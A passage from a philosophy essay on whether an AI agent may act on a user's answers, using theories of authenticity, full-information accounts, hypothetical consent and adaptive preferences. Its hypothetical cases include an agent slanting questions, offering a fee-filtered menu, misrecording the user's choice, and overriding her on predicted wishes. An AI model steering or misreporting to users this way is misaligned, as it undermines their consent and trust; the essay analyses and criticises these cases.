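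Ann and Beth are now the same in the respects that matter to a structural theory. Frankfurt must therefore treat them alike, as must anyone who holds what the philosopher Taylor Cyr calls a structuralist view, on which freedom depends on a person's psychological structure at the time of action. Most people feel that Beth's new devotion to work is not her own, at least at first. Anyone who shares that reaction has to look beyond her present state of mind.

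Philosophers disagree about what explains this reaction. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes one camp that attributes it to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions, and another that attributes it to the damage manipulation does to her psychological capacities. On the first explanation, even Maria's neutral conversation is suspect, because nobody has ultimate control over how a question reaches them. On the second, a friendly remark about other families hardly matters, because it leaves all of Maria's values and her ability to reflect intact. Beth's case shows that history can matter, but it is a poor guide to how much a slightly slanted question matters.

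### Christman's test

John Christman gave the historical view its most useful form for judging a single want. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions from 1991, which come to this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to how it developed, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
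3. The reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth fails the test because the person she was before the brainwashing would surely have resisted. The test applies whether or not anyone meant to influence the person. Maria fails if she would have resisted had she noticed how the agent's wording was leading her towards "donate".

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admitted two problems with this. Irrelevant accidents could change what a person would have done in the imagined situation. People can also value a result but dislike how they came by it. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate their crotchety teacher's methods. They would have resisted the lessons, but it would be odd to say that their love of playing isn't theirs.

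Christman's revised account, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), handles the pianist better. A person must be competent to act on a value or commitment and able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that they would not be alienated from it if they reflected on it at length, in light of how it arose and with nothing distorting the reflection. For Christman, being alienated from it means feeling and judging that it cannot belong in an acceptable story of one's life. The pianist can resent the teacher and still be glad to play, and so need not be alienated from playing. (Enoch's nonalienation is a different idea, which concerns whether an outcome fits a person's deep commitments.)

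*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) explains that Christman based his test on alienation because identification seemed to him too weak if it means merely acknowledging a trait as one's own, and too strong if it means endorsing the trait wholeheartedly, since most people live with some inner conflict. Quante replies that Christman's test is too permissive because it excludes only severe alienation and gives little guidance on the ordinary cases between that and wholehearted endorsement.

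The 2009 account also fits small decisions poorly, because Christman wrote it for a person's basic organising values and commitments, which don't usually include a want about some boxes of books. Few people would find their life story unacceptable because they had donated their father's books, even if an agent had nudged them into it. If applied directly to Maria's answer, the test would therefore pass nearly anything she said. The 1991 conditions work better here, despite their faults.

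Both versions rely on what a person would think if they reflected. The review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone who never examined their life could then count as fully autonomous, and that other people could in principle make this judgment for them. Such judgments are a hazard when an AI agent makes them. An agent that decides what Maria would think on reflection, and acts on that, repeats the error of donating the books because of what it read in her diary.

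### A want that is seconds old

Neither family of theories requires a desire to be long-held. For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own because of how they relate to it now. He also describes caring, which extends over time. To care about something is to want to keep wanting it, at least until one has reached the goal. This condition concerns only the future, so Maria can begin to care about finding readers for the books when the agent asks, and she needs to keep caring only until the charity has them.

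A want that has just formed has almost no history, so whether a historical theory can count it as the person's own depends on whether the theory requires a good history or only the absence of a bad one. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers this question for responsibility by imagining adults who have just come into existence and have never acted. If such a person could be responsible for what they do next, then what matters is that nobody has tampered with them. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, describes several historical theories of autonomy as requiring that a person's past be free of certain kinds of manipulation. A want that Maria formed a few seconds ago, in answer to a fair question, can easily meet such a requirement.

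So Maria's answer can be authentic even though she constructed it. It may be inauthentic if it clashes with her standing commitments or if something went wrong in how she formed it. The planning theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fit this pattern too. They require an action to cohere with a person's longer-term plans, so the want behind the action can be new as long as the plans have been in place for a while.

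Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a paper on how recommendation algorithms affect people's identities, accepts that authentic wants can be constructed. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. A colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and as she thinks about the question, she comes to want to be a painter and endorses that want. In a sense, the conversation constructed it. Brown still thinks the lawyer can get the answer wrong, because building a good life out of new desires requires knowing what sort of person one is.

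Brown therefore treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so one person can be more authentic than another in one respect and less in another. One dimension is volitional alignment, which Brown takes from Frankfurt and which means acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. Another is self-understanding, which means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable ones. Brown mentions other possible dimensions, including commitment over time, since a person who decided anew every week who they wanted to become would not seem authentic.

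On this account, Maria's "donate" could be well aligned but poorly informed. She might endorse it completely without knowing that, three months later, she will want the notes her father wrote in the margins. This is more realistic than a single division between real and unreal wants, but the agent still needs a yes or no on whether it may send the van on Friday. If authenticity comes in degrees along several dimensions, someone has to decide how much of each is enough for permission. Brown's account, which concerns better recommendations, doesn't try to settle that.

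### When Maria has no commitment that bears on the books

So far Maria has had some attitude for her answer to fit, such as a dislike of clutter or a love of libraries. Now suppose she has none. She doesn't read much, she got on well enough with her father but isn't attached to his things, and she doesn't need the money or the shelf space. She could just as easily have typed any of the three answers.

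People often make choices that don't come from their values, such as which dessert to order or which train seat to take, and others usually act on those choices without asking again. A strict theorist could say that such a want isn't the person's own and gives an agent no authority to act on it. But Quante warns that an overly demanding theory would disqualify many decisions we ordinarily respect and end up justifying paternalism.

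Frankfurt describes a case almost exactly like Maria's. Someone has an idle inclination to flick away a crumb and is quite willing to act on it. They don't care about the crumb and would not mind if the desire vanished, but they act freely because nothing in them opposes it. Maria's "donate" passes the structural test for the same reason, and so would "sell" or "keep", however she came to type them. When a person has no relevant commitments, almost any answer will pass. In such cases the answer has authority simply because the person gave it, so the structural view becomes the endorsement view.

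Historical theories can still apply, because Maria may care a great deal about people steering her even if she doesn't care what happens to the books. If she detests sales patter, she might have resisted a warm remark about other families as soon as she noticed it, and Christman's first condition would then count against her answer.

Or she may never have thought about that either. If the agent asks "Do you mind that I mentioned what other families do?", she will construct that answer too, and the question's wording could sway it. There may be no fact about whether she would have resisted, only facts about what she would say if asked in different ways. Christman's worry about irrelevant accidents is most serious in this case, and his test gives no clear result.

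Quante's own proposal is more helpful. He would presume that people are autonomous and withdraw the presumption only when someone has a specific reason to challenge it. This fits ordinary practice and would let Maria's idle "donate" stand. The proposal is weaker for conversations with software, because Maria sees only one wording of the question and so is badly placed to raise a challenge. The company that built the agent can see how answers change with the wording. The presumption is fair to Maria only if someone with that information has a duty to use it.

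### Maria's four answers

Maria's reply to the neutral question is authentic on both kinds of theory. The random order may have tipped her towards "donate", but Frankfurt allows for chance, and it is hard to imagine her objecting if she learned that the agent had shuffled three plain options. Her reply would not be authentic if it clashed with something she already cares about, such as a promise to her brother that she has momentarily forgotten. An agent that knows about the promise should mention it before calling the charity.

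The theories disagree about the slanted question. If Maria is content with "donate", a structural theorist will accept it as hers, whatever the agent said to produce it. On Christman's 1991 test, it depends on how she would have reacted had she seen how the wording influenced her. The answer is hers if she would not have minded, but not if she would have felt pushed and started again, even if the remark about families was true and a designer wrote it innocently. The test therefore protects her from a well-meaning but clumsy agent, which a list of threats and lies could not do. The drawback is that her permission depends on a hypothetical reaction that neither she nor the agent can observe. An agent that knows it slanted the question should therefore not rely on the answer if it can ask again in plainer words.

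Among the three buttons, "donate" is probably her own choice. Like the pianist, she could resent the menu and still be happy with what she chose from it. But she would have preferred the idea of inviting the former pupils, and nothing in the conversation helped her discover that, so she does badly on Brown's dimension of self-understanding. Whether she passes Christman's 1991 test depends on how much she learns when she imagines attending to the process. She may not mind if she notices only that there is no space to type, but she would probably resist if she also learned what was missing. Christman's conditions don't specify which case to imagine. Other writers look for a more specific fault in wants shaped by a set of options, such as injustice (Enoch) or covert influence (Colburn).

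Structural theories do worst in the case of the false record. Maria accepts the donation, gives a reason for it and has no wish to change anything, so the donation is hers by Frankfurt's standard of satisfaction. Historical theories give a better result because she would very likely have resisted if she had known that she typed "keep", and because the summary discouraged her from reflecting by presenting the matter as closed.

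Brown gives a case that shows what is wrong. Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees conservative religious posts in her social media feed and infers that she behaves like a conservative. She starts distancing herself from her family to correct a trait she doesn't have, when the algorithm was responding only to her neighbourhood. Maria, similarly, is standing by a decision she didn't make, so her "yes, that's right" doesn't permit the agent to donate the books. The agent has to tell her that she typed "keep" and ask what she wants now.

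## The view that only reflectively stable wants have authority

Christman's test depends on how Maria would react if she saw where her want came from. On a more demanding view, an AI should act on what she would want if she knew every relevant fact and had time to think, and the answer she types has authority only if it matches that want. A want is reflectively stable if she would still have it after further information, thought and repeated asking.

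The view descends from theories of what is good for a person, which date back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended such theories in 2012 as a basis for the ethics of machines. But a theory of what is good for Maria doesn't settle what her agent may do, so the view needs an account of how the two are connected.

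### Brandt and Railton on full information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Only the facts may influence the desire, not rewards, punishments or evaluative language. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process, whatever it was a desire for.

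Maria might want the books gone because their smell reminds her of a long childhood illness. Brandt would have her repeatedly picture what the books contain and what she could do with them. If her aversion faded, he would call it irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Whether an aversion fades depends partly on how firmly a person's associations are fixed, which may have little to do with whether the facts count against the aversion.

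Peter Railton's account replaces the treatment with advice. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Milk will make him worse, and water will help. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to want water. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Railton's general definition, on which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

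The doubled "want" allows for wants that full information would remove. Someone who wants to see a film needs to look up the times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. Similarly, a fully informed Maria would not want a valuation of the books for herself, but she could still want the actual Maria to get one.

### Fred's diamond

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a related idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without really helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

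Working out a volition means predicting what a changed version of the person would choose, and Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual person. The distance is short in Fred's case, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. Spread is how widely the prediction scatters across outcomes. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

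Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to humankind rather than to any one person. It is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Yudkowsky proposed it as the starting rule for a superintelligence powerful enough to reshape everyone's future. The rule leaves options open where the outcome depends on decisions people have not yet made.

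Yudkowsky offers little support for letting Maria's agent overrule her in the name of her volition. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He makes an exception for a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway, which he regards as close to murder. Giving away some books is nowhere near as serious. He also denies that a coherent extrapolated volition has any moral authority, and says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

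### Why stability is attractive

Stability looks like a good way to tell a settled want from an effect of wording. If Maria types "donate" whichever option comes first and whatever the agent says about other families, the wording didn't cause her answer. If she types "donate" after one remark and "keep" after another, the wording caused at least one of those answers. This test avoids a problem with using a list of threats and lies, because nobody has to find out whether a designer meant to steer her.

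The view also accounts for mistakes. Maria may not know that one of the books is a first edition worth more than all the others together, or that the library pulps most of what people give it. An agent that knew these things and sent the van anyway because she had typed the word would treat her the way Fred's overly literal helper treats Fred. If Maria has no commitments that bear on the books, structural theories of authenticity accept any answer, but stability still distinguishes an answer she would repeat from one she would not.

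### Is there one fully informed standpoint?

Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), among other objections to such accounts, that nobody could occupy the standpoint they describe. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains that someone can compare licorice ice cream with peach because tasting one doesn't change their palate. But a person deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change personality so completely between them that no independent personality would be left to prefer one.

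David Sobel had raised similar problems in 1994. He considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser mad.

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests that an account limited to what a person is capable of knowing might escape her argument. In a post, crazy88 instead proposes a parliament of simulated selves, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. A practical tool for an AI can tolerate some error, so the parliament might work as one even if it fails as a definition of a person's good. However, the voting rules would help determine what the person "wants".

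Rosati's objection is much stronger for choices between lives than for choices like Maria's. She can decide what to do with her father's books without experiencing every life she could lead. She needs to know the dealer's price and the library's plans, and perhaps to spend an afternoon reading the notes in the margins.

A small version of the problem can survive even so. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Maria could be in this position if she would miss the books once they were gone and resent them if they stayed. She might know both facts. In Yudkowsky's terms she is muddled, and more information won't help, because it reveals the muddle without resolving it.

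### Whose wishes are they?

Rosati also questions why the actual person should listen to the adviser, even if the adviser could exist. Norlin compares this to a chocolate-hater whose imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to order chocolate pie. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, which has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. Sobel adds that an idealised self might consider the actual person so limited that they would be better off dead.

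Desire-based theories ought to take this seriously. Their guiding thought, according to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

Railton's version partly answers the objection, since the informed labourer is supposed to advise the actual one, not report his own tastes. But Shemmer points out that an adviser needs some standard for adjusting the advice to the person receiving it. Telling the adviser to be benevolent would mean telling him to promote the labourer's well-being, which is what the theory set out to define. Zhuang (2025) argues similarly in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the account either struggles to explain why its verdicts should matter to the person or becomes circular.

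Rosati herself allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that made someone look for better information. Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of their motivation, so a full-information account can include them. Fumagalli (2025) defends informed-preference theories more generally, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. It is sensible for an agent dealing with books to keep the idealised Maria close to the real one, by adding facts she would plainly want to know and leaving her character unchanged.

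One of Shemmer's examples is a problem for this view even then. A man's informed self converts to a religion, though nothing he has learned requires him to, and wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to do so. Similarly, an informed Maria might become a passionate collector after a month with her father's books, without knowing anything that obliges anyone to collect. Her enthusiasm would not give the agent a reason to refuse when the actual Maria says "donate".

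### Would have agreed, did agree

Even if Maria's idealised self is clearly Maria and clearly wants one thing, that self hasn't told the agent to do anything. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water. Water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help a thirsty person.

Yet hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter. Enoch describes three unconscious patients who each need a blood transfusion. The first would agree to it if she were awake. The second, a Christian Scientist, would refuse on religious grounds. The third would refuse because of a fear of needles that he doesn't identify with and might like to lose. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first and third patients. Treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, because it would go against a commitment close to the core of who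 she is.

Enoch asks why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent would serve the same concern. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, the fit with a person's deep commitments, but not sovereignty. When Enoch asks for the salt at dinner, his daughter sometimes refuses to pass it because she worries about his health. If he insists, what he would have chosen under better conditions is irrelevant.

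A critic might say that hypothetical consent never justifies anything, even treating an unconscious patient. If the first patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify it on its own. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. The treatment is permissible because she would agree, whatever her reason. He finds this reply less convincing when the question is what someone would accept if she were rational, because that is already a question about the reasons. So the reply better supports relying on a prediction of what Maria would say if she knew about the first edition than on a prediction of what she would say if she reasoned ideally.

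The same paper mentions a case from Japa Pallikkathayil that fits Maria's situation. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The agent may be certain that Maria would say yes to donating. As long as she is awake and answering messages, that certainty is a reason to expect a quick reply, and she can still object if the agent doesn't wait for it. But if a pipe bursts over the boxes while she is on a flight, the agent may have the books moved based on what she would say.

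All of this assumes that Maria would give one answer. If her answer depends on how the agent raises the subject, she could give several, and careful reflection may not reduce them to one.

### Illustration: the same facts in two orders

The numbers in this illustration are invented. They show how reflection can produce a stable want without having uncovered one.

Leave donation aside, and let $d$ be Maria's leaning between selling the books and keeping them. A positive $d$ means that she leans towards selling, a negative $d$ means that she leans towards keeping, and she starts at 0. The agent raises two considerations. Money adds 1 and memories subtract 1. After each of them her leaning grows by 0.5 in whichever direction it then points, because she warms to an option once she has begun to favour it:

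$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t + 0.5\,\operatorname{sign}(d_t + a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the effect of the consideration, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign function gives $+1$ for positive numbers, $-1$ for negative numbers and $0$ for zero.

| Order | After the first consideration | After the second | Maria wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, then memories | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.0 | sell |
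| Memories, then money | 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | −1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.0 | keep |

Maria considers the same two things in both conversations and knows the same amount at the end of each. Without the growth of 0.5, she would finish at 0 either way, because money and memories cancel out. Her final leaning therefore comes entirely from the process of thinking it over.

Asking Maria again doesn't reveal this. If the agent only repeats the question, she gives the same answer. If it takes her through both considerations again in the same order, she becomes surer of that answer, moving from 1.0 to 2.0 or from −1.0 to −2.0. She also becomes surer if it reverses the order. The Maria who wants to sell hears about memories first and drops to 0, then hears about money and rises to 1.5. The Maria who wants to keep the books also passes through 0 and ends at −1.5.

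A stable answer is therefore good evidence that Maria isn't reacting to a passing mood and will probably want the same thing when the van arrives. But she may not have wanted it before the conversation, and an equally careful conversation might have left her just as sure of the opposite. Stability doesn't rule out interference either, since attitudes that other people implant can last a week, and the brainwashed Beth would defend her new values for years.

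### Retreating to wants that survive every order

A defender can raise the standard so that a want has authority only if Maria would arrive at it whatever order the questions came in. The illustration gives this some support. Suppose money matters twice as much to her and adds 2. With money first she goes to 2.5 and then 2.0, and with memories first she goes to −1.5 and then 1.0, so she wants to sell either way. If memories still subtract 1, order reverses the result only when money adds between 0.5 and 1.5, where the two considerations are fairly close. A test across orders would pick out the cases where Maria's concerns clearly favour one option.

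Nobody can run the test on Maria, though. After the first conversation she already has a leaning, so a second conversation in a different order wouldn't start from neutral. With five considerations, there are 120 possible orders. The agent would have to try them on a model of her or see how similar people answer. Either way it would get a prediction, which is evidence of what she would agree to but not her agreement.

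It is also unclear what should happen to wants that fail the test of reflective stability. If they have no authority, Maria cannot authorise a sale or donation of her own books whenever the considerations are close, and the books stay in their boxes, which amounts to keeping them. Asking her is most useful in these decisions, which include those Chang calls hard choices, so it is a mistake to deny her a say because she could reasonably have gone either way.

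Yudkowsky handles such cases better. When a volition has a wide spread, he wants the system to keep options open and wait for people to decide. He doubts that a single theory will settle moral questions and expects that people will have to find answers "the hard way, by making the decision". If the same is true of Maria's books, her decision settles a question that extrapolation could not, and its unpredictability is no reason to discount it.

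The claim that only stable wants have authority is therefore too strong, but an agent can still test for stability to decide how careful to be. Yudkowsky suggests that distant or scattered predictions should count more as reasons to stop something than as reasons to start it. If an agent expects Maria to regret a donation under most ways of raising the subject, it has a good reason to tell her so before Friday, but it isn't authorized to sell the books instead.

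### Stability in the four conversations

Maria's answer to the neutral question may or may not be stable. If she would have typed "donate" whatever the order of the options, the charity can have the books under both the strict view and the endorsement view. If she would have typed "keep" had the shuffle put it first, her answer has no authority under the strict view. That is hard to accept, because the agent asked fairly and she thought about her answer. The agent may donate the books, but since a donation is difficult to undo, it would do well to mention that she can change her mind until Friday.

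The view is most useful when a question's wording is slanted. Maria would have typed "keep" if the agent had mentioned keeping the books first and added a remark about memories, so her "donate" is unstable, whatever the designer intended. Repeating the question in plain words may not be enough, because she now leans towards donating. The agent should also tell her that its first message favoured donation, and give her the case for keeping the books. If she still chooses to donate, the agent can act on her decision, even though a different first message might have led to a different decision.

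Maria's choice among the three buttons is stable in one sense but not in another. She would press "donate" every time she saw the same menu, but would change her mind as soon as someone mentioned her father's former pupils. A fully informed Maria would want the actual Maria to invite them, so on the strict view pressing the button authorises nothing. But the agent can't send invitations on that basis, because Maria has never agreed to any. If the agent thinks of inviting the pupils, it should suggest this to her and wait for her answer.

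With the false record, Maria is in Fred's position, because she accepts the donation without knowing that she typed "keep". The correction takes one sentence and she would want to hear it, so the agent has to tell her before it does anything else. By then she may have grown fond of the idea of donating, and she may say so, fully informed, every time the agent asks. The strict view would have to accept that answer if it survived every other test, even though she might never have considered donating again without the agent's mistake.

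## What adaptive preferences show about wants shaped by the options offered

The menu Maria saw when she pressed "donate" left out the option she would have liked best. Nobody threatened her or lied to her, and she was content with her choice. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1980s. They call preferences shaped by the options a person has, or believes they have, "adaptive preferences". Most of their examples involve poverty or oppression and are far more serious than a choice about a few boxes of books. But they raise the question of what is wrong with wanting something because of the options offered, which also applies to any menu an AI agent writes.

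### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, to criticise utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster concludes that it is hard to appeal to the fox's preferences to justify keeping the grapes from him.

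A company makes the same mistake if it defends its three-button menu by citing users who are satisfied because they never saw any other options.

Elster also held that such preferences lack autonomy. He contrasted them with preferences formed through character planning, in which someone knows that an option is closed and deliberately trains themselves to want what they can have. Colburn thinks Elster was right on both points but didn't explain either. Elster defined autonomy as what is left after removing the desires that faulty mechanisms produce, but we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which mechanisms are faulty.

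Colburn finds three versions of the contrast between adaptation and character planning in Elster's work, and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is purely causal, but planning presumably has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and that doesn't make a wish for lunch suspect. The third is that in planning, a person's higher-order preferences shape their other preferences. But Friedman's obedient wife may want to be obedient only because her society has no place for independent women, in which case her higher-order preference is itself adaptive.

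### Giving up a want and forming a first one

The fox stopped wanting the grapes, whereas Maria never thought of inviting her father's former pupils and so never wanted to.

Enoch argues that we have to ask what a person prefers an option to before we can tell whether the preference is adaptive. In his example, a would-be composer ranks music first, philosophy second and law third. If she learns that she lacks the talent for music and chooses philosophy over law, her preferences have not adapted, since she always ranked philosophy above law. They adapt only if she comes to rank philosophy above music, so that she would choose it even if she could be a great composer. The effort an option requires also matters. A fox who gives up on the grapes because the climb would exhaust him has only learned how much effort they take, and he can still believe that they are sweet.

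By this standard, Maria's choice from the three-button menu is not adaptive. She prefers donating to selling or keeping, and has no view about the pupils. The menu determined which options she compared, but may not have affected how she ranked them.

Suppose instead that Maria tells the agent she would like each former pupil to choose a book, and the agent replies that it cannot arrange this. By evening she has decided that the pupils would hardly remember her father and that the library is a better home for the books. If she has learned nothing new about the pupils or the library, she has stopped wanting the first option because she can't have it, as the fox did with the grapes.

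The agent can see what this Maria gave up, because her message is in the transcript. If the agent later finds that it can arrange the visits after all, it should tell her. The Maria who pressed a button left no such record, and there is no earlier want to compare with her answer. Constructed answers are usually like hers, so a theory that covers only abandoned wants will miss most of the effects a menu can have on people.

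### When adapting is reasonable

People adapt all the time, and are often better off for it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates the fox's reaction from what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. Someone who adapts this way drops a desire because holding on to it makes them unhappy and they have little chance of satisfying it. They might burn an old lover's photographs without persuading themselves that the lover was dull. The fox goes wrong by changing his beliefs about the grapes without evidence.

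Enoch similarly argues that the fox has reasons to stop wanting the grapes, since wanting them is painful, but that these reasons have nothing to do with the grapes. Losing the desire for such reasons is the same kind of mistake as believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. Enoch does not think this mistake makes the fox's preference any less his own.

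A want can deserve respect even if it began in coercion. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her.

Donald Bruckner argues more generally that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. His test, as quoted by Breakey, is that such a preference is rational if the person "would endorse it upon reflection". She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Maria may pass even if she gave up on the pupils for a poor reason, because she might think it over on Thursday and find that she does like the library better. The test is weaker if the pressures that shaped her preference also shaped the standards she uses to reflect on it.

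Dale Dorsey goes further. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), he argues against the common philosophical view that adaptive preferences are a reason to revise theories of morality, justice or a person's good. On his view, adaptation explains nothing by itself. This is hard to deny for menus, because every answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the choices. If that were a fault, no order in a restaurant would be valid. Adaptation still matters as a warning, because people who adapt easily will seem content with bad options. But if something is wrong with Maria's "donate", something other than adaptation must explain it.

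### Covert influence

Colburn looks for the fault in influences that have to stay hidden. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions:

1. Endorsement: if the person reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge that certain things are valuable.
2. Independence: her reflection is, or would be, free of factors that undermine the claim that she is deciding for herself.

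The endorsement condition requires only a disposition. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing it against a career in music. She still endorses her work if she knew of the alternative and could have explained her choice had anyone asked. Maria can meet this condition too, even if she typed her answer in three seconds.

The independence condition is vaguer, and Colburn fills in part of it with the idea of covert influence. An influence on someone's commitment is covert if it explains the commitment but could not do so unless it were hidden from them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. At the interval people want ice cream because of the frames, but if asked why, they talk about how good it tastes. Nobody in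 the audience could sincerely say "I want ice cream only because of some frames I didn't see". Once they learn about the frames, they either find another reason to want ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the original explanation no longer holds.

A person's own account of a commitment is normally part of its true explanation. If a man says he plays the harp because he set his heart on learning it years ago, anyone else explaining his playing would mention that ambition too. But if covert influence produced the commitment, an observer explaining it has to set the person's account aside.

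This gives Colburn the contrast Elster needed. The fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them, so the influence on him is covert. A character planner knows what she is doing, and may even use covert means as long as her decision to use them is open. Maria would still be planning her own character if she told her agent that she can never part with anything and asked it to nudge her towards giving things away without telling her how.

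In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner replies that a covert influence does not show that anything is wrong with the resulting preference. He distinguishes the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it. The frames caused the desire for ice cream, but its taste may justify the desire. What caused a preference may also differ from what now sustains it. Bruckner thinks Colburn might agree to object to a covert influence only when the person would repudiate the preference on learning of the influence. Bruckner also says that he would now ask people to reflect on how they formed a preference as well as on its content. With both changes, their views would be fairly similar.

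### Would the answer survive disclosure?

Colburn's account suggests testing an agent's question by asking whether Maria would still give the same answer, for the same reasons, if she knew how the question worked.

The words "for the same reasons" come from the ice-cream case. A filmgoer who learns about the frames and buys a cone anyway, because she is hungry, has made a new decision, but her first desire was still a product of covert influence. The version with the repudiation clause requires only that she would stand by the answer, whatever her reasons. For an agent, the difference between the versions matters mainly once it has acted on the answer, because before then it can tell Maria what it did and let her answer again.

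Maria has actually said "donate", and the test only checks whether her answer depended on something being hidden from her. So although the test is hypothetical, it does not replace her consent with a prediction.

Maria could have reached her answer to the slanted question in several ways. She may have found the remark about books going to new readers a good reason to donate. If the agent then admitted that it had put donation first and argued only for donation, she could reply that it was a good argument, and her answer would pass. It would also pass if she didn't care about the books and took the first option offered, as long as she would cheerfully admit this.

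Suppose, though, that the remark made keeping the books seem selfish. Maria typed "donate" to avoid feeling selfish, and now sincerely believes she was thinking of the readers. If she understood what had happened, she could not keep giving that explanation, so her answer fails. She might still decide to donate, but she would need a different reason.

All these Marias would have typed "keep" after a warm remark about memories, so none of their answers is reflectively stable. The disclosure test is less strict, which seems right. Someone who changes her mind because of an argument she can see has not lost control of her decision, even if she would have accepted a different argument had she heard that one first. Answers to the neutral question can also pass the test. A random order may affect which reason Maria thinks of first, but she can still act on that reason.

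The agent can't tell from the word "donate" which of these Marias it is dealing with, so it should admit that its question was slanted and ask again. The company can also explain the wording to some of its users and compare their answers with other users' answers. If the explanation changes many answers, the question probably depends on people not noticing how it works. The comparison won't show which users the wording affected, so it helps more with rewriting the question than with interpreting Maria's answer.

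For the menu with three buttons, the result depends on how much Maria learns, as it did on Christman's test. She would change her mind if she heard about the pupils, but almost anyone changes their mind on hearing of a better option. Her change of mind would show that she was missing information, not that anything about the menu had to stay hidden.

That changes if the company has left out every option that earns it no fee. Such a menu works well only while people assume it covers the sensible choices. If Maria saw a notice on the screen reading "We list only the options that pay us", she would probably ask what the others were. She might still prefer donating to selling, but she would no longer be willing to choose from those three. An agent should therefore tell people when someone has filtered a menu and on what basis, and let them type something else.

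The false record fails outright. Maria approves the donation because she thinks she has already chosen it, and that explanation no longer holds once she learns that she typed "keep".

### Flourishing and the range of options

Some influences do harm even when the person affected is aware of them. Drawing on cases that Serene Khader reported in 2011, Enoch discusses a woman who grows up in a community where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She may know exactly what custom expects of her and still prefer to go without, so her preference might pass a disclosure test.

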